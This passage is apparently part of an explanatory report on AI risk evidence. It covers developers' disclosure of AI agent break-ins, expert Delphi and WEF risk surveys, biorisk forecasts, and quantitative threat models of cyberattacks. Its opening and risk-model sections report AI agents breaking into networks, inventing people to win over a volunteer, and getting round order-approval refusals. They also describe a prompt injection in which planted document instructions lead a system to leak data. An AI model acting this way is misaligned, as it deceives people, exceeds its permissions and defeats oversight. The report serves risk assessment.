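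A testing mistake and a new hazard can both explain an incident. A laboratory is at fault for accidentally giving a system internet access, but what happens next depends on the system. Ordinary test software with the same access would not have invented people to win over a volunteer.

### What developers choose to disclose

Companies found most of the known cases by searching their own records. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. If a developer has announced no incidents, its agents may have behaved well, or it may not have searched its records. OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025, so its count could keep rising even if its agents cause no new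 incidents.

Companies also decide when to disclose an incident. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the email went to an inbox for public tips, where staff found it the next day. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that this had been a mistake.

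Outside investigators can correct some of this, but at OpenAI they worked within limits the company set. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on its own network. It could also remove non-public information from their report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) based its account of the missed warnings on OpenAI's own report.

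Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. Their findings are still the best available check on a developer's account of its own agents, but they are much weaker evidence about how OpenAI handled the warnings, which the investigators were not asked to examine.

According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether particular training caused the behaviour. Public disclosures seldom provide that much detail. The security company Manifold Security examined 59 incidents in which agents caused harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median delay before disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent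 of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version.

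## Expert surveys that rank AI risks

Incident records and case reports cover harms that have already happened. To compare those harms with ones that may never happen, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, researchers have to ask people for their judgement. The results depend on whom they ask, how they define a catastrophe and how they divide up the risks.

### The MIT-led Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They can correct misunderstandings and change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds, run from September to November 2025. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study used the 24 subdomains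 of the MIT repository as its list of risks.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make cost-effective efforts.

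The severity scale covers ten areas of harm. The table shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
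| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual. The last column gives the number of panel members who claimed expertise in each.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Experts |
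|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" means skills such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only cases where people use AI as a weapon.

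Risks with the same mean can have very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose an expert assigns probabilities of 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 per cent to the five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, which gives a mean of 3.5. Another expert who assigns 0, 10, 40, 40 and 10 per cent gets the same mean but half the chance of catastrophe. Someone who worries mainly about the worst outcomes should therefore rank the risks by the third column of the table, where competitive dynamics drops from joint first to fourth.

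The order within the top five means little on either measure. The means differ by only 0.05 points, and even the intervals for the highest and lowest chances of catastrophe overlap. The intervals show only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. A larger sample would not reveal whether the whole field is too pessimistic or too complacent.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities (12 per cent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 per cent), environmental harm (12 per cent), inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), and power centralisation (11 per cent). The experts still gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe with these mitigations.

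Mitigation changed the ranking considerably. Competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points to 7 per cent, while environmental harm, which was not in the original top five, moved up to be among the highest-ranked risks. But only 34 panel members claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a strict international treaty. A large drop could mean that a risk is easy to reduce, that work on it has already started, or simply that its percentage was higher to begin with.

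The ranking changed when all the experts, including those without expertise in a particular risk, could choose the three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5), deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1), loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6), and dangerous capabilities (21.6). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity. It may have seemed more worrying to people outside the subject, or it may cause kinds of harm that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

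### Who is vulnerable and who has to act

The panel also rated seven groups, from developers to the general public, on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how much responsibility they have for addressing it. It rated users and "affected stakeholders", such as employees whose managers use AI to make decisions about them, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. The experts gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable and gave them comparatively little responsibility.

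Saeri and colleagues point out that it is normal for the people most vulnerable to a risk not to be the ones responsible for addressing it. Airline passengers, for example, are the most vulnerable to a badly built aircraft, but nobody expects them to inspect the engines. Mandatory standards, inspections and liability give aircraft manufacturers strong reasons to protect passengers. With AI, these mechanisms are new or missing, so a developer who delays a release to make it safer bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

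Not everyone on the panel agreed about who is responsible for addressing AI risks. One expert compared AI to knives and argued that making manufacturers answer for knife crime would only produce blunt knives. Another compared developers to social media companies, which can act against false information more effectively than individual users can. Better data could settle some disagreements about vulnerability, but those about responsibility are partly moral.

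The vulnerability ratings can't show whether exposure drives a risk, because the definition of vulnerability combines exposure with sensitivity to harm. Users could get a high score because AI reaches so many of them or because they can't protect themselves.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

A risk reaches the catastrophic level if it causes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm in any other area. At the $11.6 million per death that the US emergency agency FEMA uses, a million deaths would be equivalent to $11.6 trillion, or 116 times the financial threshold.

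The published averages don't show which threshold the experts had in mind. A 12 per cent chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment may mostly reflect economic losses, while the estimate for weapons may include many scenarios with mass deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on one area of harm. Headlines that mention only the million deaths therefore make the result sound worse than it is.

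The financial threshold also doesn't distinguish a single disaster from losses that build up. One panel member thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that would come to $100 billion without any event that most people would call a catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot with six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The top of the "severe" level stayed at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level. An expert who expected such a loss had to round it up or down, and rounding up would increase the estimated chance of catastrophe.

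### Why the probabilities can't simply be combined

If each of the 24 risks had an independent 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.95 to the power of 24, or 29 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71 per cent. Under business as usual, with 18 risks at 10 per cent and six at 5 per cent, that chance would be 89 per cent.

But the risks are not independent. If an AI system helped a terrorist make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics is mostly a cause of other catastrophes. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, described it to Burnham as a risk "that creates other risks" (*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*).

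At the other extreme, a single event could account for all the catastrophes on the list. The chance of at least one would then equal the highest individual figure, 12 per cent with mitigation. The published ratings are compatible with any chance from 12 to 100 per cent, so they can't support a claim about the total risk from AI.

Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high overall probability, because they didn't ask experts for one and the outcomes are probably correlated. They write in the supplement that they chose the taxonomy partly because it was designed to have no overlaps, but they acknowledge in a footnote to the main text that dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap in practice. They could have obtained an overall probability simply by asking each expert for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe.

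### Are the experts too pessimistic?

Saeri and colleagues note several limitations of their figures. The panel members specialise in AI risk and may be more worried than other AI experts, especially the members who volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people whom the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Of the panel members who gave a region, 79 per cent were from North America or Europe.

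Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters do, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares the two groups in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median biorisk expert put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for the median superforecaster. For human extinction from the same cause, the figures were 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. But the experts expected fewer biological attacks with at least 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did.

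Saeri and colleagues reply that judging 24 technical risks takes knowledge that generalists lack. They also say that the panel's estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This is weak support, because 20 per cent and 2 per cent are also within an order of magnitude, and a government would respond to them very differently. The platform question they cite also uses a different threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

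Slattery told Burnham that the team isn't saying these things will definitely happen, only that experts think they deserve attention. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but the paper also argues that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks, citing guidelines for dams. That comparison requires roughly accurate probabilities, and a footnote describes the paper's probabilities as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

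The repeated rounds may also have influenced the answers. Before revising their severity ratings, experts could read the panel's comments and an AI-generated summary of them. A summary that gave more space to one side could have shifted many experts' ratings in the same direction. All the ratings also predate the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, so the panel might answer differently now.

### AI among the world's other risks

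The Delphi panel compared AI risks only with one another. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey that lists AI among 33 global risks, from inflation to extreme weather. The Forum used responses from 1,302 people, including academics, officials, business people and members of civil society, collected in August and September 2025. Of these people, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk on a scale of 1 to 7, over two years and over ten.

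"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as fairly distant, or that they count it under more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The second explanation is plausible because AI can contribute to misinformation, which ranked second over two years, and to cyber insecurity, which ranked sixth.

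In the same survey, AI came eighth when respondents had to name the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Its rankings of 30th over two years and fifth over ten came from a different kind of question, which used average scores. A risk can rank high in a vote if a small group considers it the most urgent, and 4 per cent of the vote was enough for eighth place. An average score also reflects the views of everyone who thinks the risk is minor.

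Rankings also depend on who is asked. In a separate survey, the World Economic Forum asked more than 11,000 people in 116 economies which five risks were most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country in the next two years. AI came first in Germany and Kuwait but was not among the top five in France, Italy or Japan.

### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

Forecasts are easier to check when they concern one clearly defined event. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists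 gave similar answers.

The difference of 1.2 percentage points is a direct forecast of how much AI amplifies an existing hazard, which the Delphi ratings don't provide. Over five years, a constant yearly risk of 1.5 per cent adds up to about 7 per cent. The Delphi panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks is three times as high, at 21 per cent, but it also covers financial losses, cyberattacks and every other kind of weapon, so the two groups may disagree less than a direct comparison of these figures would imply.

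Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Even so, the same experts may not now put the risk at 1.5 per cent. They may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be very good at practical help, and they could have changed that assumption after seeing o3.

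The experts put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent under a practical condition, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This is slightly lower than their estimate for the test, which is surprising because passing a test seems much easier than enabling so many non-experts to make a virus. Few novices in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks even with AI, so a high test score is probably weak evidence that AI is close to meeting the practical condition.

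The forecast fell from 1.25 per cent to 0.4 per cent if companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute also describes this scenario as one in which developers keep the weights of their most advanced models private. Because the lower forecast assumes that all these safeguards are in place at once, it doesn't show how much any one of them would achieve.

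### How the list changes the answer

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that listing possible problems affects how likely people think each one is. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. One group saw a diagram with six kinds of cause, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". That group attributed 7.8 per cent of failures to the seventh branch.

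Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three 39 per cent in total, so the second group should have put about 47 per cent under "other". They put only 14 per cent there and divided most of the rest among the causes they could see. When the researchers removed three different branches, "other" should have risen to 61 per cent, but people gave it 23 per cent. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

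Splitting a category into parts can raise people's estimate of the whole. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole put them at 58 per cent of deaths. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32 per cent to 53. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook. However, later experiments found that listing unusual examples can lower an estimate.

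The Delphi panel rated each risk separately instead of dividing a fixed total among them. Unlike with the car, removing one risk from the list would therefore not automatically raise the ratings of the others. But the panel had no "other" category for risks outside the taxonomy, and it did not rate crises that arise from several risks together. The taxonomy comes from published documents, so any danger missing from those documents would also be missing from the survey.

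Splitting risks into narrower categories could raise the combined figures considerably. If an analyst divided each of the 24 risks in two and the experts halved their estimates to 2.5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would stay at about 70 per cent, again assuming independence. If the experts gave both halves the full 5 per cent, it would rise to 91 per cent, even though the actual risk was unchanged. Research on splitting suggests that the result would fall somewhere in between.

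The vote on top concerns depends even more on how the risks are categorized. The list separates deliberate disinformation, which 22.1 per cent of the experts chose, from loss of a shared reality, which 21.6 per cent chose. If these were a single risk, between 22.1 and 43.7 per cent would have chosen it, depending on how many experts picked both. It could easily have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks, which the taxonomy already combines.

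The five severity levels may have a similar effect. People who are unsure how to divide 100 points tend to spread them fairly evenly, as Fox and Clemen showed in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). An expert with no idea what to expect might give each level 20 per cent, including the catastrophic one. If there were ten levels and only the top one was catastrophic, the same expert might give it 10 per cent. The panel's estimates vary widely between risks, so it clearly did more than spread points evenly, but the scale could account for some of the 5 per cent that even the least alarming risks received.

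The lists also help explain why AI looks so different in the two large surveys. The World Economic Forum lists AI as one item out of 33, with separate items for misinformation and cyber insecurity, so respondents can count much of the harm from AI under other items. The Delphi study lists 24 risks, all of them from AI. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly assigning experts a short or long list and comparing the totals for the same harms. Until they do, whether a risk ranks near the top or bottom deserves more attention than its exact position.

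## Threat models and quantitative risk models

The experts in these surveys could give a risk a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without explaining how. A threat model explains this by naming the source of the harm, the people affected and the steps in between. A quantitative risk model then puts a number on each step, and where those numbers come from depends largely on how AI changes the risk.

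### Three places to start

When AI amplifies an existing hazard, analysts can estimate the risk from past data. They multiply the rate at which the harm already occurs by the uplift that AI gives to the people who cause it. An uplift of 1.5, for example, increases the harm by half.

An exposure-driven risk may have no useful historical data, because a popular product can reach hundreds of millions of people soon after launch. Analysts instead estimate how often the product harms a user and multiply that rate by the number of users.

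For a new hazard, the analyst first has to work out what could go wrong, then describe some scenarios step by step and estimate the chance of each step. The analyst can later use early warning signs, such as near misses, to help check whether the estimates were reasonable.

Three invented examples show how this works:

- Criminals trick companies into paying false invoices, and AI helps them write more convincing ones.
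- A chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose for a medicine, and a few users end up in hospital.
- Hospitals let AI agents order their supplies, and an agent that can't get an order approved may find a way around the approval.

The central annual estimates are $25 million in added invoice fraud, 600 hospital patients, and $200,000 in unauthorised orders. Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others at their central values.

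| Example | Input | Central value | Range | Yearly harm | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Cases per year without AI | 1,000 | 900 to 1,100 | $22.5 million to $27.5 million | 1.2 |
| Invoices | Loss per case | $50,000 | $40,000 to $60,000 | $20 million to $30 million | 1.5 |
| Invoices | Uplift | 1.5 | 1.1 to 3 | $5 million to $100 million | 20 |
| Chatbot | Users | 200 million | 180 to 220 million | 540 to 660 patients | 1.2 |
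| Chatbot | Patients per million users | 3 | 0.3 to 30 | 60 to 6,000 patients | 100 |
| Agents | Orders refused per year | 1 million | 0.5 to 2 million | $100,000 to $400,000 | 4 |
| Agents | Chance of evading a refusal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | $2,000 to $20 million | 10,000 |
| Agents | Share that other controls miss | 10% | 2% to 50% | $40,000 to $1 million | 25 |
| Agents | Loss per incident | $20,000 | $5,000 to $100,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | 20 |

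In each example, most of the uncertainty comes from the input that describes what AI does. Police and companies already count invoices and users, but they have much less experience with uplift or with agents that evade a refusal.

For the invoices, an uplift of 1.1 adds a tenth of the existing harm, while an uplift of 3 adds twice the existing harm. The added harm therefore varies twentyfold, even though the highest uplift is less than three times the lowest. A better estimate of uplift would help this analyst far more than better crime statistics would.

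The chatbot's developer could run a year-long trial with 100,000 users and find no cases. With 95 per cent confidence, that would rule out only rates above about 30 per million, the top of the range in the table. The developer would have to follow many more users to narrow that range.

The range for the agents is so wide because even measured rates of overstepping differed by a factor of nearly 2,000 between Anthropic's tests and AISI's. The hospitals can use their logs to improve the estimate without waiting for a large loss. On the central figures, agents would try to evade about 100 refusals a year, and other controls would stop 90 of those attempts. If the hospitals found 9,000 stopped attempts in a year's logs instead, the central estimate would be about a hundred times too low.

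### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The agent example starts from a scenario that someone has already thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* proposes a way to search for scenarios systematically. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for spacecraft and nuclear power stations. They use it to estimate the chance of each sequence of failures that could, for example, damage a reactor's core, and they can often calculate these estimates from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in a way that nobody had listed.

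The proposed framework starts from four categories: the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (what it has access to) and its impact domains (where harm could occur). It has five levels, from these categories down through groups, aspects and clusters of hazards to individual hazards. For example, a power grid failure caused by AI is a hazard under the aspect "societal infrastructure and institutions", which belongs to the impact domains category. The lists at the lowest levels are a starting point, to which assessors add the hazards that suit their own system.

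Assessors look for these hazards in three ways:

- **Bottlenecks:** they imagine that one aspect reaches the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible.
- **Competence and incompetence:** they look for harm from a system that succeeds at something people don't want, and from one that fails at something they do want. A system can also combine the two, if it plans well but follows safety rules badly.
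- **Interactions:** they combine aspects. An AI system with strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network could plan attacks that it couldn't plan if it lacked any one of them.

Assessors then trace a path from the system to the harm. In one example, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among the files an AI system consults. The system later retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question and follows the instructions to send confidential data to an outsider. An assessor could find this path by working forward from the system's ability to take in documents, or backward from the leak.

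Harm can also build up and spread along a path. If a diagnostic system is slightly biased against one group of patients, the harm adds up over many diagnoses, and it spreads if other hospitals adopt similar models. The framework calls these processes "accrual" and "correlation". Including them lets assessors account for exposure-driven harms that a search for single dramatic failures would miss.

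Precise probabilities would make little sense for events without precedent, so assessors choose broad bands that span orders of magnitude. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the scoring, a ten-level matrix combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. The suggested formula for likelihood is:

**chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that the misuse causes harm**

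If those chances were 50, 10 and 1 per cent, multiplying them would give 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000. The middle term suits criminals better than AI agents acting on their own. For an agent, the assessor would have to replace it with the chance that the system uses the capability harmfully without anyone asking it to.

The framework is designed for breadth, on the principle that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues object that its systematic search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. For new hazards, this drawback is probably worth accepting, because a precise estimate for a familiar scenario gives no protection against one that nobody considered.

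### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, chose depth instead. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. All of them are existing hazards, and each model multiplies four factors:

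**yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack**

To estimate each attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided it into steps using the MITRE ATT&CK list, which has 14 broad types of step. These include getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving from one computer to another. They kept only the steps whose failure would end the attack, so an attacker has to complete every remaining step.

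Modest AI help with every step of an attack can raise the chance of success more than a large amount of help with one step. In a hypothetical attack with five steps and a 60 per cent chance of completing each, the whole attack succeeds 7.8 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance of completing one step to 90 per cent, the attack succeeds 11.7 per cent of the time. If AI instead raises the chance for all five steps to 70 per cent, the attack succeeds 16.8 per cent of the time.

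The baseline figures for the case without AI came from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and mostly date from before criminals used AI widely. Murray and colleagues used two sets of test problems to estimate what AI adds. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real security flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts estimated, for example, an attacker's chance of completing a certain step with help from an AI model that could solve every puzzle up to a given difficulty.

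Nine cybersecurity experts answered such questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal files and demand payment. They gave a best guess and a range for each factor, discussed their answers and revised them. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post by SaferAI. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then drew random values from the ranges many times to show how much the total damage could vary.

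### More attacks and better attacks

With late-2025 AI, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing, because AI could already help attackers research their victims and write personalized messages. If AI could solve all the test problems, the estimates would be significantly higher still.

Murray and colleagues found that AI increased risk through both the quantity and the quality of attacks, and that the most important of the four factors varied by scenario. They divided the increase among the factors by comparing logarithms, as in the earlier fraud example. AI improved an attack's chance of success in seven of the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts predicted that attackers who made more attempts would be more likely to be arrested.

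The estimated damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall seems to be an artefact, because they often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and left out rare, very expensive attacks. If 95 per cent of attacks cost $1 million and 5 per cent cost $100 million, the average is about $6 million. Without the expensive attacks, it is $1 million.

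In the scenario with human experts, their probabilities differed from the simulated experts' by 6 per cent on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The comparisons between scenarios therefore deserve less confidence than the results for small companies.

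Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to AI and that defences stayed the same, and both assumptions tend to raise the estimated damage. The late-2025 level predates the models that completed AISI's simulated attacks in 2026, which could make the estimates too low. Neither set of test problems measures the ability to deceive people, although phishing had the largest increase. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

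The results for single steps may be more useful. In the small-company scenario, attackers without AI were more likely to fail at gaining higher privileges than at moving between computers, but attackers with late-2025 AI were more likely to fail at moving between computers. A company that expects its attackers to use AI might therefore put more effort into separating the parts of its network.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* takes a similar approach, using historical cases and separately considering attackers' ability to build a worm, their willingness to release it and the resulting damage. The main obstacle for attackers is finding "elite exploits", flaws in widely used software that let a worm take control without anyone clicking on anything. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to find them, worms that damage data would plausibly add billions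 of dollars a year in losses.

When cybersecurity experts and forecasters in a 2025 pilot survey assumed that ability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, GovAI reports. The higher estimate depends on that assumption, so it doesn't measure how likely AI is to provide the ability.

### When the class is wrong

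A model that starts from a historical rate fails if that rate is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers sabotaging a uranium plant. If no amateur has ever tried, the model multiplies zero attackers by the uplift from AI, and the result is zero however capable AI becomes. They say entirely new threats need a different kind of model.

The mistake is harder to notice when the historical rate isn't zero. Suppose criminals break into 500 companies in a country each year, and AI raises that by a fifth, to 600. AI agents also carry out 20 million tasks a year for ordinary customers, and one task in 100,000 ends in a break-in that nobody ordered, which adds 200 cases. An analyst who classifies all break-ins as amplified crime and forecasts them from past crime rates would predict 600 instead of 800.

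The analyst would also misjudge how events affect the number of break-ins. If the police arrested half of the criminals, the analyst would expect break-ins to fall to 300, but the true number would be 500, because arrests don't affect the agents. If companies doubled their use of agents, the analyst would expect no change, but there would be 200 more break-ins.

The opposite mistake is to ignore useful data by treating a familiar harm as entirely new. Someone who did this with voice-clone fraud would have to guess how often people fall for an urgent call from a supposed relative, although the police have years of records on such calls. The estimated range could be as wide as the one for the hospital agents, whereas an uplift model would give a much narrower range.

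Exposure-driven risks are hard to estimate when the rate of harm per user depends on the number of users. In Critch and Russell's story about stress advice, multiplying the trial's rate by the number of users would have greatly underestimated the harm. Gradual harms are even harder to estimate, and Murray and colleagues don't claim that their general method works for risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption.

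Some hazards that AI amplifies still have to be assessed with the methods used for new hazards. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. Hackers have attacked power grids before, so this is an amplified hazard. But to cause that much damage, the attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, which is 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. The historical rate of small attacks is weak evidence of how likely one on that scale is, so the analyst has to work through scenarios instead.

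### False precision

Multiplying many guesses can produce a figure that looks more certain than any of them. Suppose a model multiplies ten inputs, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. If the experts are too optimistic about every input by a factor of two, the model will understate the risk by a factor of 1,024.

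A commenter on SaferAI's forum post argued that researchers should simply ask experts how much total damage they expect. Experts who agree on each step but disagree on the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI's models also omit effects that could completely change the estimate. For example, very profitable attacks would attract many more attackers, and heavy losses would lead companies to improve their defences.

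SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that each expert may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It also wants to know where the risk comes from, which a single total doesn't show. But it agreed that its models are too static, and it wasn't sure that more accurate answers to narrow questions make up for the errors in combining them. It hopes to use both methods and compare them.

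The main defence of quantitative risk modelling is that people can correct assumptions only if someone has written them down. Its precedent is nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the commission itself rejected some of its findings in 1979. However, the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the major failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with such events.

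The precedent supports writing assumptions down more than it supports trusting the first figures. Correcting the figures also requires data, and SaferAI hasn't yet compared its models with real incidents. That comparison should be possible for amplified hazards. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses hardly change, reviewers can easily see that something is wrong. A qualitative forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

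For new hazards, there may be no losses to compare risk estimates with until it is too late. SaferAI accepts that loss of control over AI differs from the nuclear case and is taking a more qualitative approach to it. Numerical estimates of loss-of-control risk are most useful as records of the assumptions behind them, and near misses are the most likely source of corrections.

### Where to break the chain

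A threat model can help people choose protective measures even when its numbers are poor. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path from an AI capability to its effects on society into five links:

1. **Development:** a company creates an AI system with a certain capability.
2. **Diffusion:** the system becomes available to users.
3. **Use:** someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, deliberately or not.
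4. **Initial harm:** the first harmful event happens.
5. **Impact:** further damage follows.

In one example, a criminal uses a language model to write personalized phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm is that the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes later, when a foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses.

Developers can act on the first two links by leaving out a dangerous capability or restricting who can use the system. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to become harder as the cost of training falls. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions can also block good uses. For example, leaving out all information about viruses to keep a model from helping terrorists would also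 keep it from helping medical students learn about them.

They therefore want more attention to the later links, where society can adapt to AI already in circulation. Measures that *avoid* harm make dangerous use harder or more costly, for instance by keeping staff contact details private. Measures that *defend* make the attempt less likely to succeed, as when a company trains its staff to recognise phishing or gives very few people access to secret files. Measures that *remedy* limit the damage afterwards. For example, the arms manufacturer could keep false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer wouldn't know which to trust.

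The same division applies to other threats. A government could counter AI-assisted election manipulation by criminalising interference, helping voters check where a video came from and, in extreme cases, rerunning the election. To prepare for attacks on critical infrastructure, hospitals can keep backup power and cities can practise restarting the grid. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work.

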